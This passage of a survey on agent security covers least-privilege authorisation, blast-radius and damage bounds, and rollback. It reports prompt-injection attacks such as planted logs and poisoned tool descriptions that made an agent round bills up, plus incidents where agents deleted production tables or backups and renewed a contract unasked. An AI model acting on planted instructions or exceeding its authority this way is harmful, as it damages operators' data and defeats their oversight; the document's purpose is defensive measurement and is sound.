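*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) uses AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic terminal tasks, to test whether models can grant an agent only the permissions it needs. Before the work starts, the model receives the instruction and the terminal environment and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the task and an attack each succeed under the model's policy.

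A policy can be wrong in two ways, which need separate measures:

omission rate = needed permissions left out ÷ needed permissions

excess rate = unneeded permissions granted ÷ permissions granted

Suppose a task needs 10 permissions, and a model grants 12, of which 8 are correct. The omission rate is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%, and the excess rate is 4 ÷ 12 = 33%. The agent would probably fail at the task and still have access it does not need.

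Yan and colleagues found this combination often, even in frontier models. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would not fix it, because stricter policies tend to omit more and generous ones tend to expose more. Giving the models more time to reason did not help either, because each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Some produced broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others produced tight policies that broke the task.

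Splitting the job into two stages reduced attack success for every model tested. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists every permission the task might require, then checks whether the task justifies each permission and whether it is sensitive. For models that tended to write overly tight policies, this also improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%.

According to Xu, AuthBench defines the smallest correct policy by comparing policies' read, write and execute permissions and selecting the one with the fewest. Its creators acknowledge that the boundary may not be unique, because different agents can complete a task by different routes. A model might therefore propose a reasonable policy for its route and lose marks because the reference policy is based on a different route. Good performance on AuthBench would also not guarantee good behaviour later, since models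 sometimes choose stronger tools than they need even when weaker ones are available.

### Privilege over time

A permission that an agent needs for two minutes can remain available for months. Standing privilege is access that stays available whether or not a current task calls for it, and an analyst can measure it in hours:

standing privilege = Σ hours for which each privileged permission is available

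The invented shop's eight write tools are available around the clock, which gives 8 × 24 × 90 = 17,280 tool-hours over 90 days. Suppose the agent completed 6,000 tasks in that period, each using one of two write tools for two minutes. Those tasks would use 200 tool-hours, or about 1% of the total. Removing the six unused write tools would cut the total to 4,320 tool-hours, but the remaining two would still be idle 95% of the time. Eliminating that idle access would require granting a tool when a task begins and revoking it when the task ends.

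Vaughan (2026), drawing on work by Santos-Grueiro, describes a related problem called lingering authority, in which a temporary capability remains available after the reason for granting it has passed. He writes that every major coding agent has this problem by default, because it receives its tools at the start of a session and keeps them until the end. Periodic reviews are too slow to catch such cases. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* notes that organisations often review their employees' access once a quarter. At that pace, an unnecessary permission granted on a random day would go unreviewed for about 45 days on average.

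A credential's lifetime limits how long a stolen copy is useful. A token stolen at a random moment remains valid for half its lifetime on average, or 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year token. Short lifetimes do much less to restrain a hijacked agent that can renew its own tokens. It therefore helps to tie expiry to the agent's work as well as to elapsed time. Zhu and Wang propose that certificates should also expire after a set number of conversational turns or once the authorised action is complete.

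Some permissions outlive the people responsible for them, like the access to supplier data that an agent kept after its owner left the company. The corresponding measure is

orphaned share = active permissions with no current owner ÷ active permissions

The age and power of orphaned permissions matter as much as their share. One administrator permission that has had no owner for two years may need more urgent attention than 20 read-only permissions whose owner left yesterday.

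### The agentic posture vulnerability

Security teams usually track software flaws by their CVE numbers, which identify publicly known defects in products. An agent with too much access may have no such defect, so there is no number to track and no update to install. In August 2026, Salomon and colleagues proposed keeping a record of these weaknesses under the name agentic posture vulnerability. An agent's setup qualifies if it meets four conditions:

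1. The combination of settings and access that creates the weakness lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check before it happens, or leaves too little evidence for the organisation to trace and govern it.

In one anonymised case, three developers on the same team had turned off the approval step for their coding agents' commands because the confirmations interrupted their work. Their development environments also contained credentials that could reach production databases. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE commands, which delete an entire database table, against production systems. In both cases, the developer had recently created the table as scratch space and intended to rebuild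 it. A review found that the deletions were authorised, and no production data was lost.

The organisation did not class the commands as security incidents, and the unused share would not have revealed a problem either, because the agents had used their permission to delete tables for legitimate work. The weakness was that the controls did not distinguish scratch tables from critical ones. A measure at the level of arguments could have detected this, because the work required permission to delete only two particular tables and the agents could delete others.

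Under the proposal, the record stays open even if the agents never issue another DROP TABLE command, because the same access could allow a different harmful action during another task. To close it, the organisation must show, for every affected configuration, that the effect is now impossible, narrower or reliably checked, or that someone has explicitly accepted the risk. For the three developers, Salomon and colleagues suggest read-only access to production by default, temporary additional access when a task requires it, and a separate authorisation before any command that changes the structure of a production database. The team would then retest all three configurations. A count of closed records should list accepted risks separately, because accepting a risk leaves the agent's authority unchanged.

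The paper deliberately sets a threshold for opening a record instead of giving a numerical score. It suggests setting priorities by factors such as impact, the number of reachable systems and the gap between the agent's expected tasks and its effective authority, but it does not validate any way of combining them. The harm an agent could do with that authority must be calculated separately.

The authors state that the case does not show how common such weaknesses are. Outsiders cannot check the case because the underlying records are confidential. All three authors work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. They predict that teams using these records will fix more weaknesses, and sooner, than teams that only respond to alerts, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

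## Measuring how much damage an agent could do

The permission gap counts the permissions an agent has but doesn't need, not how much harm they could cause. An unneeded permission to read one log file adds as much to the count as an unneeded permission to delete a customer database. To estimate the potential damage, an analyst has to trace what the agent could reach with each permission and measure the harm it could do there.

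### Reach through credentials, tools and resources

Analysts can trace an agent's reach on a graph whose points are the agent, credentials, tools and resources. An arrow runs from one point to another if control of the first gives access to the second. The agent's reach is every point the arrows lead to from the agent, directly or through other points.

At PocketOS, a graph of the agent's access would have shown that a single token within its reach gave access to both the data and its backups. A list of the agent's tools would not have revealed this danger.

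Adding a weight for each resource turns reach into a number:

damage potential from x = Σ w(v), summed over every resource v reachable from x

Here x is the starting point, such as a stolen token, and w(v) is the harm the analyst assigns to losing control of v. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) uses this sum to compare ways of issuing credentials. Suppose three services each have a weight of 1. If the first can create credentials for the second, and the second for the third, then taking over the first exposes all three, so the sum is 3. It is 2 for the second service and 1 for the third. If a central issuer supplies each service directly, the sum is 1 for each service. Taking over the issuer exposes all three under either design, and the remedy is to divide the services among several independent issuers.

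That division works only if services reject credentials from other groups' issuers. Taipale and Lainio note that services in separate groups may all accept credentials from one shared issuer, which creates paths around the intended boundaries. The graph has to record which credentials each service actually accepts. Their model also leaves out flaws in the software that checks credentials and ways of moving between systems without a credential, so an agent's real reach could be larger than the model shows.

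The result also depends on the attacker's entry point. *PRISM* (2026), which applies the method to agents' tools, argues that two sets of tools with the same number of privileges can differ greatly in security because an attacker will choose the best entry point. For a worst-case figure, the analyst calculates the sum from each entry point and reports the largest.

Some harm requires two permissions together. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email, and can therefore leak the documents without exceeding either permission. A graph with only single-step arrows would show two harmless-looking endpoints, so the analyst needs to add a third, disclosure, that becomes reachable when both of the others are.

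### The Blast Radius Index

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes a weighted sum called the Blast Radius Index (BRI), which scores a single action by three kinds of harm:

BRI = w₁ × Δdata + w₂ × Δfiles + w₃ × Δprivilege

- Δdata is the amount of data the action sends out without authorisation.
- Δfiles is the amount of the file system it modifies.
- Δprivilege is the amount of additional access it gains.
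- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for these three harms, and they add up to 1.

The survey describes each Δ as a normalised volume of compromised assets, which suggests a scale from 0 (nothing affected) to 1 (everything affected). If the database records in the invented shop count as files, a write that corrupts 100 of the 400,000 has a Δfiles of 0.00025 and, with equal weights, a BRI of about 0.00008. The index is small because it covers one action, which an agent that goes wrong may repeat hundreds of times.

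As with attack-surface scores, the choice of weights can decide the ranking. An agent that could leak all of a company's data but change nothing would score w₁, and one that could wipe every file but leak nothing would score w₂. With equal weights, both would score 0.33, which looks moderate despite the damage either could do. The index also has no term for money or legal commitments, so the unauthorised contract renewal by OpenAI's invoice agent would score close to zero.

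The survey's definition requires only that the weights add up to 1. It does not specify who should set them or offer evidence that the resulting scores predict losses. Other authors have tried different approaches:

- *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores add-on skills for agents on five dimensions, and gives blast radius a weight of 2 out of a total of 9. The authors justify their weights by argument, for example that scanners of program code are least able to detect how far harm spreads.
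- *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) weights each service by its share of traffic, multiplied by the estimated probability that an action will degrade it. Traffic is measurable, but a backup service may receive few requests and still be essential.
- *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) avoids weights by recording the highest of five levels that an unauthorised effect reaches. One level, for example, covers effects that reach the agent's own container but not the machine that hosts it. This scale shows how far an effect spread, but not how many records it affected along the way.

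To validate a set of weights, researchers would need to score past incidents and check whether higher scores went with larger losses. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* uses 50 past incidents only to divide its scores into low, medium and high. An action labeled high therefore scores above about two-thirds of those incidents, but would not necessarily cause large losses.

Reporting each harm in its own units is safer than combining them into a single index until someone validates the index's weights. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. Four separate numbers are harder to rank than one index, but a manager can understand and challenge each of them.

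### When failure spreads between agents

If agents exchange messages or delegate work, harm can spread beyond the agent that first went wrong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* measures this with the Cascade Failure Probability (CFP):

CFP(θ) = Pr(F ÷ K ≥ θ, given that agent A₁ is compromised)

K is the number of agents in the group, F is the number that fail, and θ (theta) is a chosen fraction of the group. Suppose testers compromise one agent in a group of ten and repeat the test 200 times. If at least three of the ten agents fail in 24 of those runs, CFP(0.3) is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%.

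The formula includes A₁ among the K agents. If a compromised agent counts as failed, CFP(0.1) in a group of ten is automatically 100%, so θ must exceed 1 ÷ K to be informative. The result also depends on which agent the testers compromise. An agent that assigns work to all the others is likely to spread more failures than one that only returns search results, so testers should report a figure for each starting agent.

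CFP counts failed agents without accounting for what each one can do. Three failed agents that can only read public web pages may matter less than one that can make payments. *HARP* (2026) measures the severity of the spread by comparing harm in the attacked agents with harm across the whole group. It measures harm by how far the agents' behaviour departs from a reference run, so it doesn't directly measure damaged records or lost money.

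### How much damage fits into the time available

Reach describes what an agent could eventually affect. An agent that works at a limited speed, and that somebody stops, may affect much less:

maximum damage = the smaller of (total reach) and (action rate × containment time × harm per action)

The invented shop's agent can make 30 writes a minute, each affecting up to 100 records, and containment takes 15 minutes. In that time it can make 30 × 15 = 450 writes and alter up to 45,000 records, or 11.25% of the 400,000 it can reach. At that rate, the agent would need about 133 minutes to alter all of them, so faster containment reduces the damage only if it takes less time than that.

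| Change to the invented shop | Writes before containment | Records affected, at most | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 45,000 | 11.25% |
| Cached tokens stop working at once | 300 | 30,000 | 7.5% |
| Limit of 5 writes a minute | 75 | 7,500 | 1.9% |
| Limit of 10 records per write | 450 | 4,500 | 1.1% |

The agent handles 2,000 tasks a month, or about one every 22 minutes, so the rate limit would rarely interfere with normal work. A bulk price change might need an exception. The rate limit also takes effect before anyone has noticed a problem, whereas faster revocation helps only after an alert.

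The calculation is valid only if each input is a maximum. An average containment time would understate the damage in every incident that takes longer than average to contain. The rate must cover all the agent's tools, credentials and simultaneous copies. If the shop applied its limit of 5 writes a minute to each session separately, five parallel sessions could make 25 writes a minute.

Harm per action is the input most likely to be wrong. The PocketOS agent deleted a database and its backups in one call, so no limit on calls per minute would have helped. In the shop, a single command that deletes a whole table would count as one write but affect 400,000 records. The figure of 45,000 therefore holds only if a control outside the agent rejects any write that affects more than 100 records.

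The example also covers only changes to records. Data theft needs a separate calculation, using the rate at which data can leave the system, because an agent that can read faster than it can write could leak more records than it could alter. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they are sent. That approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read sensitive records and could disclose them by another permitted route.

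Finally, the bound assumes that detection does not depend on how fast the agent writes. The shop's four-minute alert might fire for an agent making 30 writes a minute but not for one making a single write a minute. At that pace, the agent could alter all 400,000 records in 4,000 minutes, or 2.8 days. A limit of 200 writes a day would extend this to 20 days and prevent any burst from affecting more than 20,000 records in one day.

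### Limits on accumulated quantities

A total limit works only if the running count carries over when an agent delegates work. Muruaga proposes a budget that caps several quantities, including cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects and computing cost. Software outside the model tracks how much of the budget the agent has used, and any sub-agent starts from that amount. Otherwise, an agent could reset its budget by handing the rest of the work to another agent.

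Muruaga defines the maximum blast radius as every permitted resource whose score fits within the remaining budget. This set can exaggerate the danger. If ten resources each score 0.4 and the remaining budget is 0.5, all ten are in the set, but the agent can affect only one, because the 0.1 left afterward is too little for another. Whoever deploys the system supplies the scores, so the same question applies to them as to the weights in the BRI.

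Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built and tested *RATION*, a system that limits quantities that add up across an agent's actions, without combining them into one score. In their example, a planted log entry repeatedly induces an agent to restart a service. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. RATION sets limits for each task from two sources.

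Before work begins, a language model turns the user's request into explicit constraints, which are rules about particular tools. A rule can restrict a value (such as an email recipient), limit a single action (at most $200 per transfer), or limit a total (at most three emails). A limit on each action doesn't limit the total, so an agent restricted only to $200 per transfer could still send $10,000 in 50 transfers.

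Implicit limits come from past runs of similar tasks. A language model sorts earlier requests into categories, such as making payments or managing files. For each category, RATION lists the tools that past runs used and records total tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the units of text a model processes). It sets the threshold for each count at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs, so about one in twenty of those runs would have exceeded it. With fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold is the highest value seen.

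During the task, ordinary software checks every proposed call against these rules. If a call breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the list, RATION blocks it and reports the broken rule to the agent. If a call would cross one of the three behavioural thresholds, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires the call. RATION then multiplies that threshold by 1.5, and the agent may propose the call again.

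The behavioural thresholds are therefore checkpoints that an agent can pass if it persists. A threshold of 10 write calls would rise to 15 after one intervention and to about 76 after five, so an analyst can't use the original threshold in a worst-case damage calculation. Du and colleagues designed this response for tests without a human present, and expect deployed systems to ask the user instead.

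### What RATION achieved

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in the content that agents read. The hardest, DTap, covers 14 domains, including finance, medicine and software development.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
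| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION preserved most useful work on all four. On DTap, a defence that fixes the list of tools in advance had a lower attack success rate, 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of tasks under attack.

The DTap result is the most relevant to current agents because Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for it and the older GPT-4.1 for the other three benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1 partly because GPT-5.4 without any defence already had an attack success rate of 0.0% on AgentDyn and 0.2% on AgentDojo. The near-perfect results on those two benchmarks therefore show what RATION adds to a model that is easy to mislead.

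The DTap average also hides large differences between domains. In customer service, the attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 4.0%. In coding it fell only from 69.7% to 35.3%, while the share of tasks completed under attack dropped from 97.5% to 85.4%. One possible reason is that coding agents often use tools that accept any command. Du and colleagues acknowledge that such tools give RATION less structure to write rules about.

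They also switched on the controls one at a time, using DTap's telecoms domain and AgentDyn:

| Controls in use | Attack success rate, telecoms | Attack success rate, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus explicit limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

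Most of the protection came from limits the user stated. The thresholds from past runs did not change the attack success rate in telecoms. On AgentDyn, they cut that rate by 4.5 percentage points, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Thresholds at the 80th percentile and at the maximum gave similar results.

RATION also helped when no attacker was present. In 12 tasks where a requested web page was missing, undefended agents took unsafe actions in 83.3% of runs, mostly probing parts of the site the user had not asked about. Agents with RATION took no unsafe actions. The test is small, but it covers harm that defences against planted instructions may miss.

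An attacker who knows about RATION can succeed more often. Du and colleagues let automated attackers refine their text over as many as 200 runs per telecoms task, and the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All the successful attacks altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. In one case, the altered description included an instruction to round bills up to the next $10, so the agent reported a $75.89 bill as $80.00. RATION did not intervene because it checks tool calls, not the agent's answers. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%, even when the attackers adapted to that safeguard.

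RATION also depends on representative past runs. When Du and colleagues replaced these with runs of artificially generated requests, attack success barely changed, but the share of harmless ASB tasks completed fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. They add that particular fields will need their own risk measures, which someone has to specify and validate. RATION counts harm only within a single task, so it would not detect small harms spread over many tasks.

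None of these results directly measures how much damage an agent could do. The attack success rate counts a theft of $10 and a theft of $10,000 as one success each. To find out how much RATION reduces the possible loss, testers would need to record the size of the harm in the runs where an attack still succeeds.

### Attempting calls that should fail

Reach graphs and damage bounds describe the controls an organisation believes it has. A token may allow more than its label suggests, a service may accept credentials from an unexpected issuer, or a rate limit may apply to each session instead of each agent. Testers can find such errors by attempting calls that the controls should deny. OpenAI recommends testing the intended path and plausible ways round it, and keeping evidence of what the testers attempted and what happened.

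For the invented shop, testers could try to:

- change 101 records in one write
- make a sixth write within a minute after setting the limit to five
- divide the writes between two sessions
- delete a whole table
- use a token after revocation

Testers should try forbidden calls on a copy of the database or on dummy records, since any of these calls might succeed. Each test also needs a matching call that should be allowed. For example, if a service with a 100-record limit rejects a write of 101 records, the cause might be a misspelled field name. A successful write of 100 records with the same fields would rule that out.

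Muruaga tests the controls by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the model had already been compromised, so the result depends only on the controls. Asking the agent to make the forbidden calls is a poor test, because if the model refuses, the call never reaches the controls. A different model, or the same model given a cleverer prompt, might not refuse.

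In these tests, Muruaga's own system reduced successful data theft on AgentDojo from 75–100% to zero in all four domains. It did so by prohibiting combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. Destructive actions were harder to stop, because a single permitted call can cause the damage. A check against the declared task reduced them from 38.6% to 4.0%, and reduced unauthorised manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The controls also blocked some legitimate work, lowering task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

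Testers can report the share of forbidden calls that succeed, but they should also trace what each successful call reaches. If 3 of 200 forbidden calls succeed, the failure rate is only 1.5%, but one of those calls might open the entire database. The analyst should add each newly discovered path to the graph and recalculate the damage bound. OpenAI advises treating meaningful changes to a tool's actions as relevant to security, because an update can give a read-only connector the ability to write. Testers therefore need to repeat the tests after such updates, even if the agent's own settings haven't changed.

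## Measuring whether actions can be undone

The damage bound for the hypothetical shop counts every altered record equally, so it is 45,000 whether the agent overwrote delivery notes that the shop can restore from a copy or triggered emails that sent customers' addresses to strangers. Measures of reversibility distinguish these outcomes, because only the first can be undone.

### Reversibility classes

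*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes to study how well the agent can adapt when its user changes the instructions midway. The same classes also describe how far operators can recover from an error or an attack.

- Idempotent actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. (The name is loose. In ordinary usage, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of setting a price to $10.)
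- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and attach a default rule to each.

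| Class | Condition | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
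| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without human help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may provide this record without meeting the other two conditions.

Suppose the invented shop's agent goes wrong and makes all 450 writes that fit into the 15 minutes before containment. The shop sorts them as follows:

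| Writes | Share | Effect | Class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 80% | Change stored fields, such as prices | Restorable | Write back the values from a snapshot |
| 72 | 16% | Also place orders with suppliers | Compensable | Cancel the orders for a fee |
| 18 | 4% | Also trigger emails that contain other customers' details | Irreversible | None |

At 100 records per write, the 18 irreversible writes could expose up to 1,800 customer records. If cancelling the orders from one write cost $50, compensating for all 72 such writes would cost $3,600. Under the default rules, the agent could have made only the 360 restorable writes on its own unless the shop had approved a budget for supplier orders.

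An action's reversibility class does not measure its severity. A restorable change that stops customers from paying for an hour may harm the shop more than an irreversible email to one person. Waghmare and Sufi therefore add reversibility to limits on severity and authority rather than replacing those limits.

Asking for approval also interrupts a lot of harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded harmless runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. A simpler rule that mainly distinguished reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of requests. However, the finer classes caught the attacker's action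 in all 29 attacks the researchers could trace to a particular call, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. They caught the 11 additional attacks because they treated visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out.

### What each tool must declare

A class is reliable only if the facts behind it are correct. For each tool, somebody has to record the inverse or compensating action, who may run it, what it costs and how long it remains available. For the shop's supplier orders, the entry might list a cancellation request that the purchasing staff can send within 24 hours for a fee.

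The time limit means an action's class can change after the agent has acted. If the shop noticed the supplier orders after 30 hours, it could no longer cancel them. The irreversible share of the 450 writes would rise from 4% to 20%, because the 72 orders would count as irreversible along with the 18 emails.

Tools rarely come with this information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker add hints that the tool only reads data, may destroy data, or contacts outside systems. The hints do not include an action's inverse, who may run it, its cost or its time limit. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into classes and compared these with labels they had assigned themselves. The classes and labels differed for 118 tools (25%), partly because no combination of hints maps to the compensable class.

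The researchers' full registry covers 536 tools and labels 333 of them (62%) as having no effect. Of the other 203, it labels 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 (15%) restorable. These labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, 75 ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The differences show that a tool's class depends on assumptions a reviewer has to make, such as whether an outsider might see the change. The 51% match rate does not measure accuracy, because the check was not independent.

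The class can also depend on a tool's arguments and surroundings. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored a draft from a rich-text editor. The registry therefore classifies a tool by the broadest effect it can have, and applies a narrower class only when the arguments match an explicit rule. A tool with no entry and no trusted hints counts as irreversible.

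### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task with a single figure:

reversibility ratio = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all tools available for the task

If five of the shop's eight write tools were reversible, its ratio would be (12 + 5) ÷ 20 = 85%. But the 12 read-only tools guarantee a ratio of at least 60%, even if nobody could undo any write. Similarly, counting R0 and R1 tools as reversible in the registry gives 364 ÷ 536 = 68%, but only 15% of the tools that change something are reversible. A ratio for write tools alone is more informative.

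The ratio also counts tools, not actions. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions that cannot be undone without some loss. This holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least in proportion to their share of the tool list. An agent with one email tool among 20 might never use it, or use it for half of its actions. Once logs exist, an analyst can calculate the share from the agent's writes. In the shop's incident, it was 360 ÷ 450 = 80%.

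The ratio is mainly useful in design, because an analyst can compute it before the agent runs. Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model cannot recall a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. To reduce the harm from such actions, developers have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

### POLAR's graded score

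Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score a proposed action before the agent runs it. For each tool that changes something, an expert writes down how to undo its effect. POLAR searches these entries for a series of undo steps, checks them against the current state of the database, and gives each step a score φ (phi) between 0 and 1:

| How the step undoes the action | φ |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse | w |
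| An inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensating action | w × (1 − loss) |
| No way back, or an effect on an outside party | 0 |

Here w is the expert's confidence in the entry, and loss is a weight for what compensation cannot return, such as a cancellation fee. The score for the whole series is that of its weakest step:

φ(series) = the smallest φ of any step

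POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete series or if the score is below 0.80. If the shop's expert gave supplier orders a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the orders would score 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so POLAR would allow them. A loss of 0.2 would reduce the score to 0.76, so POLAR would block them.

Taking the minimum prevents many easily undone steps from hiding one irreversible step, but it doesn't account for quantity. One supplier order scores 0.855, and so do 72 of them, although their fees add up. The shop would still need a limit on the total. A low φ is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the expert doubts the entry or that compensation is expensive. Testing the undo step would address the doubt, but expensive compensation calls for a budget.

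Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models in three domains (airline, retail and telecoms), attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. With POLAR, average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are allowed to request.

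Even the airline gains do not show that the reversibility score helped. The researchers also ran a version that recognised only exact inverses. The airline entries contain none, so it blocked almost every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Refusing more actions of any kind might therefore explain the improvement. Task reward does not measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

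### Snapshots and later work

The simplest rollback restores a snapshot, a copy of the system's state at one moment. This also undoes any legitimate changes people have since made to what the snapshot covers. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file and then had a second writer change another paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more cautious procedure, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit, kept that work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the mistake and kept the later work. When both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person.

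Databases have the same problem. In another test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's change by deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state, but also destroyed the new row. A rollback test should therefore check that the agent's change is gone and that later legitimate changes remain. The invented shop's customers keep placing orders while the agent misbehaves, so restoring only the values that the 360 writes changed is safer than replacing the entire database.

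### Compensating actions in reverse order

Restoring a snapshot does not cancel an order with a supplier. For work that spans several systems, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga pattern in 1987. It divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent creates a discount code and applies it to 50 orders, it has to remove the code from the orders before deleting it.

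Researchers have adapted this pattern to language-model agents. Kang and colleagues report that Chang and Geng's SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. Recovery therefore depends on logic that a language model wrote. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, groups changes into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. It keeps a stack of executed actions, and a severity score determines whether it commits the transaction or an undo agent reverses it.

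Compensating actions can fail. If each of the shop's 72 compensations had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be 0.99⁷², or 48%. Operators therefore need to record how often compensations work, not just list one for every step.

Anyone undoing an agent's work has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues propose going back to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's revised instructions, and undoing the work from that point on. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this worked about as well as a complete restart, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. After an incident, the same approach would work only if investigators correctly identified the first harmful action.

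### Staging effects before they become final

Rollback is easier if the agent's changes have not yet reached the real system. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and treats each task as a transaction. File changes go into a shadow copy that the agent can see but other users cannot. Emails and other external actions wait in an outbox. When the task is ready to finish, Cordon checks the changes and waiting actions together with the data they came from. It then either commits the task, which makes the file changes real and releases the outbox, or aborts it and discards both.

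Chen and colleagues compared Cordon's rollback with three ways of restoring files in Git, a common version-control system. They scripted five failed tasks, without calling a language model, and ran 15 trials of each method. Recovery time here covers the failed step, the rollback and a check that work could resume.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median recovery time | Median leftover changes | Trials able to resume |
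|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The two simplest Git methods left behind files that Git was not tracking. Adding a clean-up step removed most of them, but Git still failed to restore changed file permissions in one of the five tasks. Cordon rolled back fastest, but its overall recovery was slowest because it does more bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. The number of leftover changes is a more useful measure than speed, since a fast rollback that leaves 73 differences has not restored the system.

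These times apply to work that Cordon has not yet committed. If its checks approve a harmful change, Cordon commits it, and the operators need some other way to recover. The 4-millisecond figure therefore does not measure how long the fictional shop would take to repair its live database.

To test whether staging interferes with normal work, Chen and colleagues ran harmless tasks from two benchmarks. On τ-bench, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it, a difference they attribute to chance. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 100% both times. They do not report running times for these tasks, but they do for 45 workflows designed to include a risky action. These workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a person approved every request. When the person rejected the requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the tasks ended early.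 Excluding the wait for approval, Cordon's processing took 22–23% of the running time.

The agent completed the risky action in all 45 workflows without Cordon and in none with it. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so a perfect result on them is weak evidence about other attacks. Cordon also cannot stage changes it cannot observe, such as those made through an unsupported plugin.

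### What a restore leaves behind

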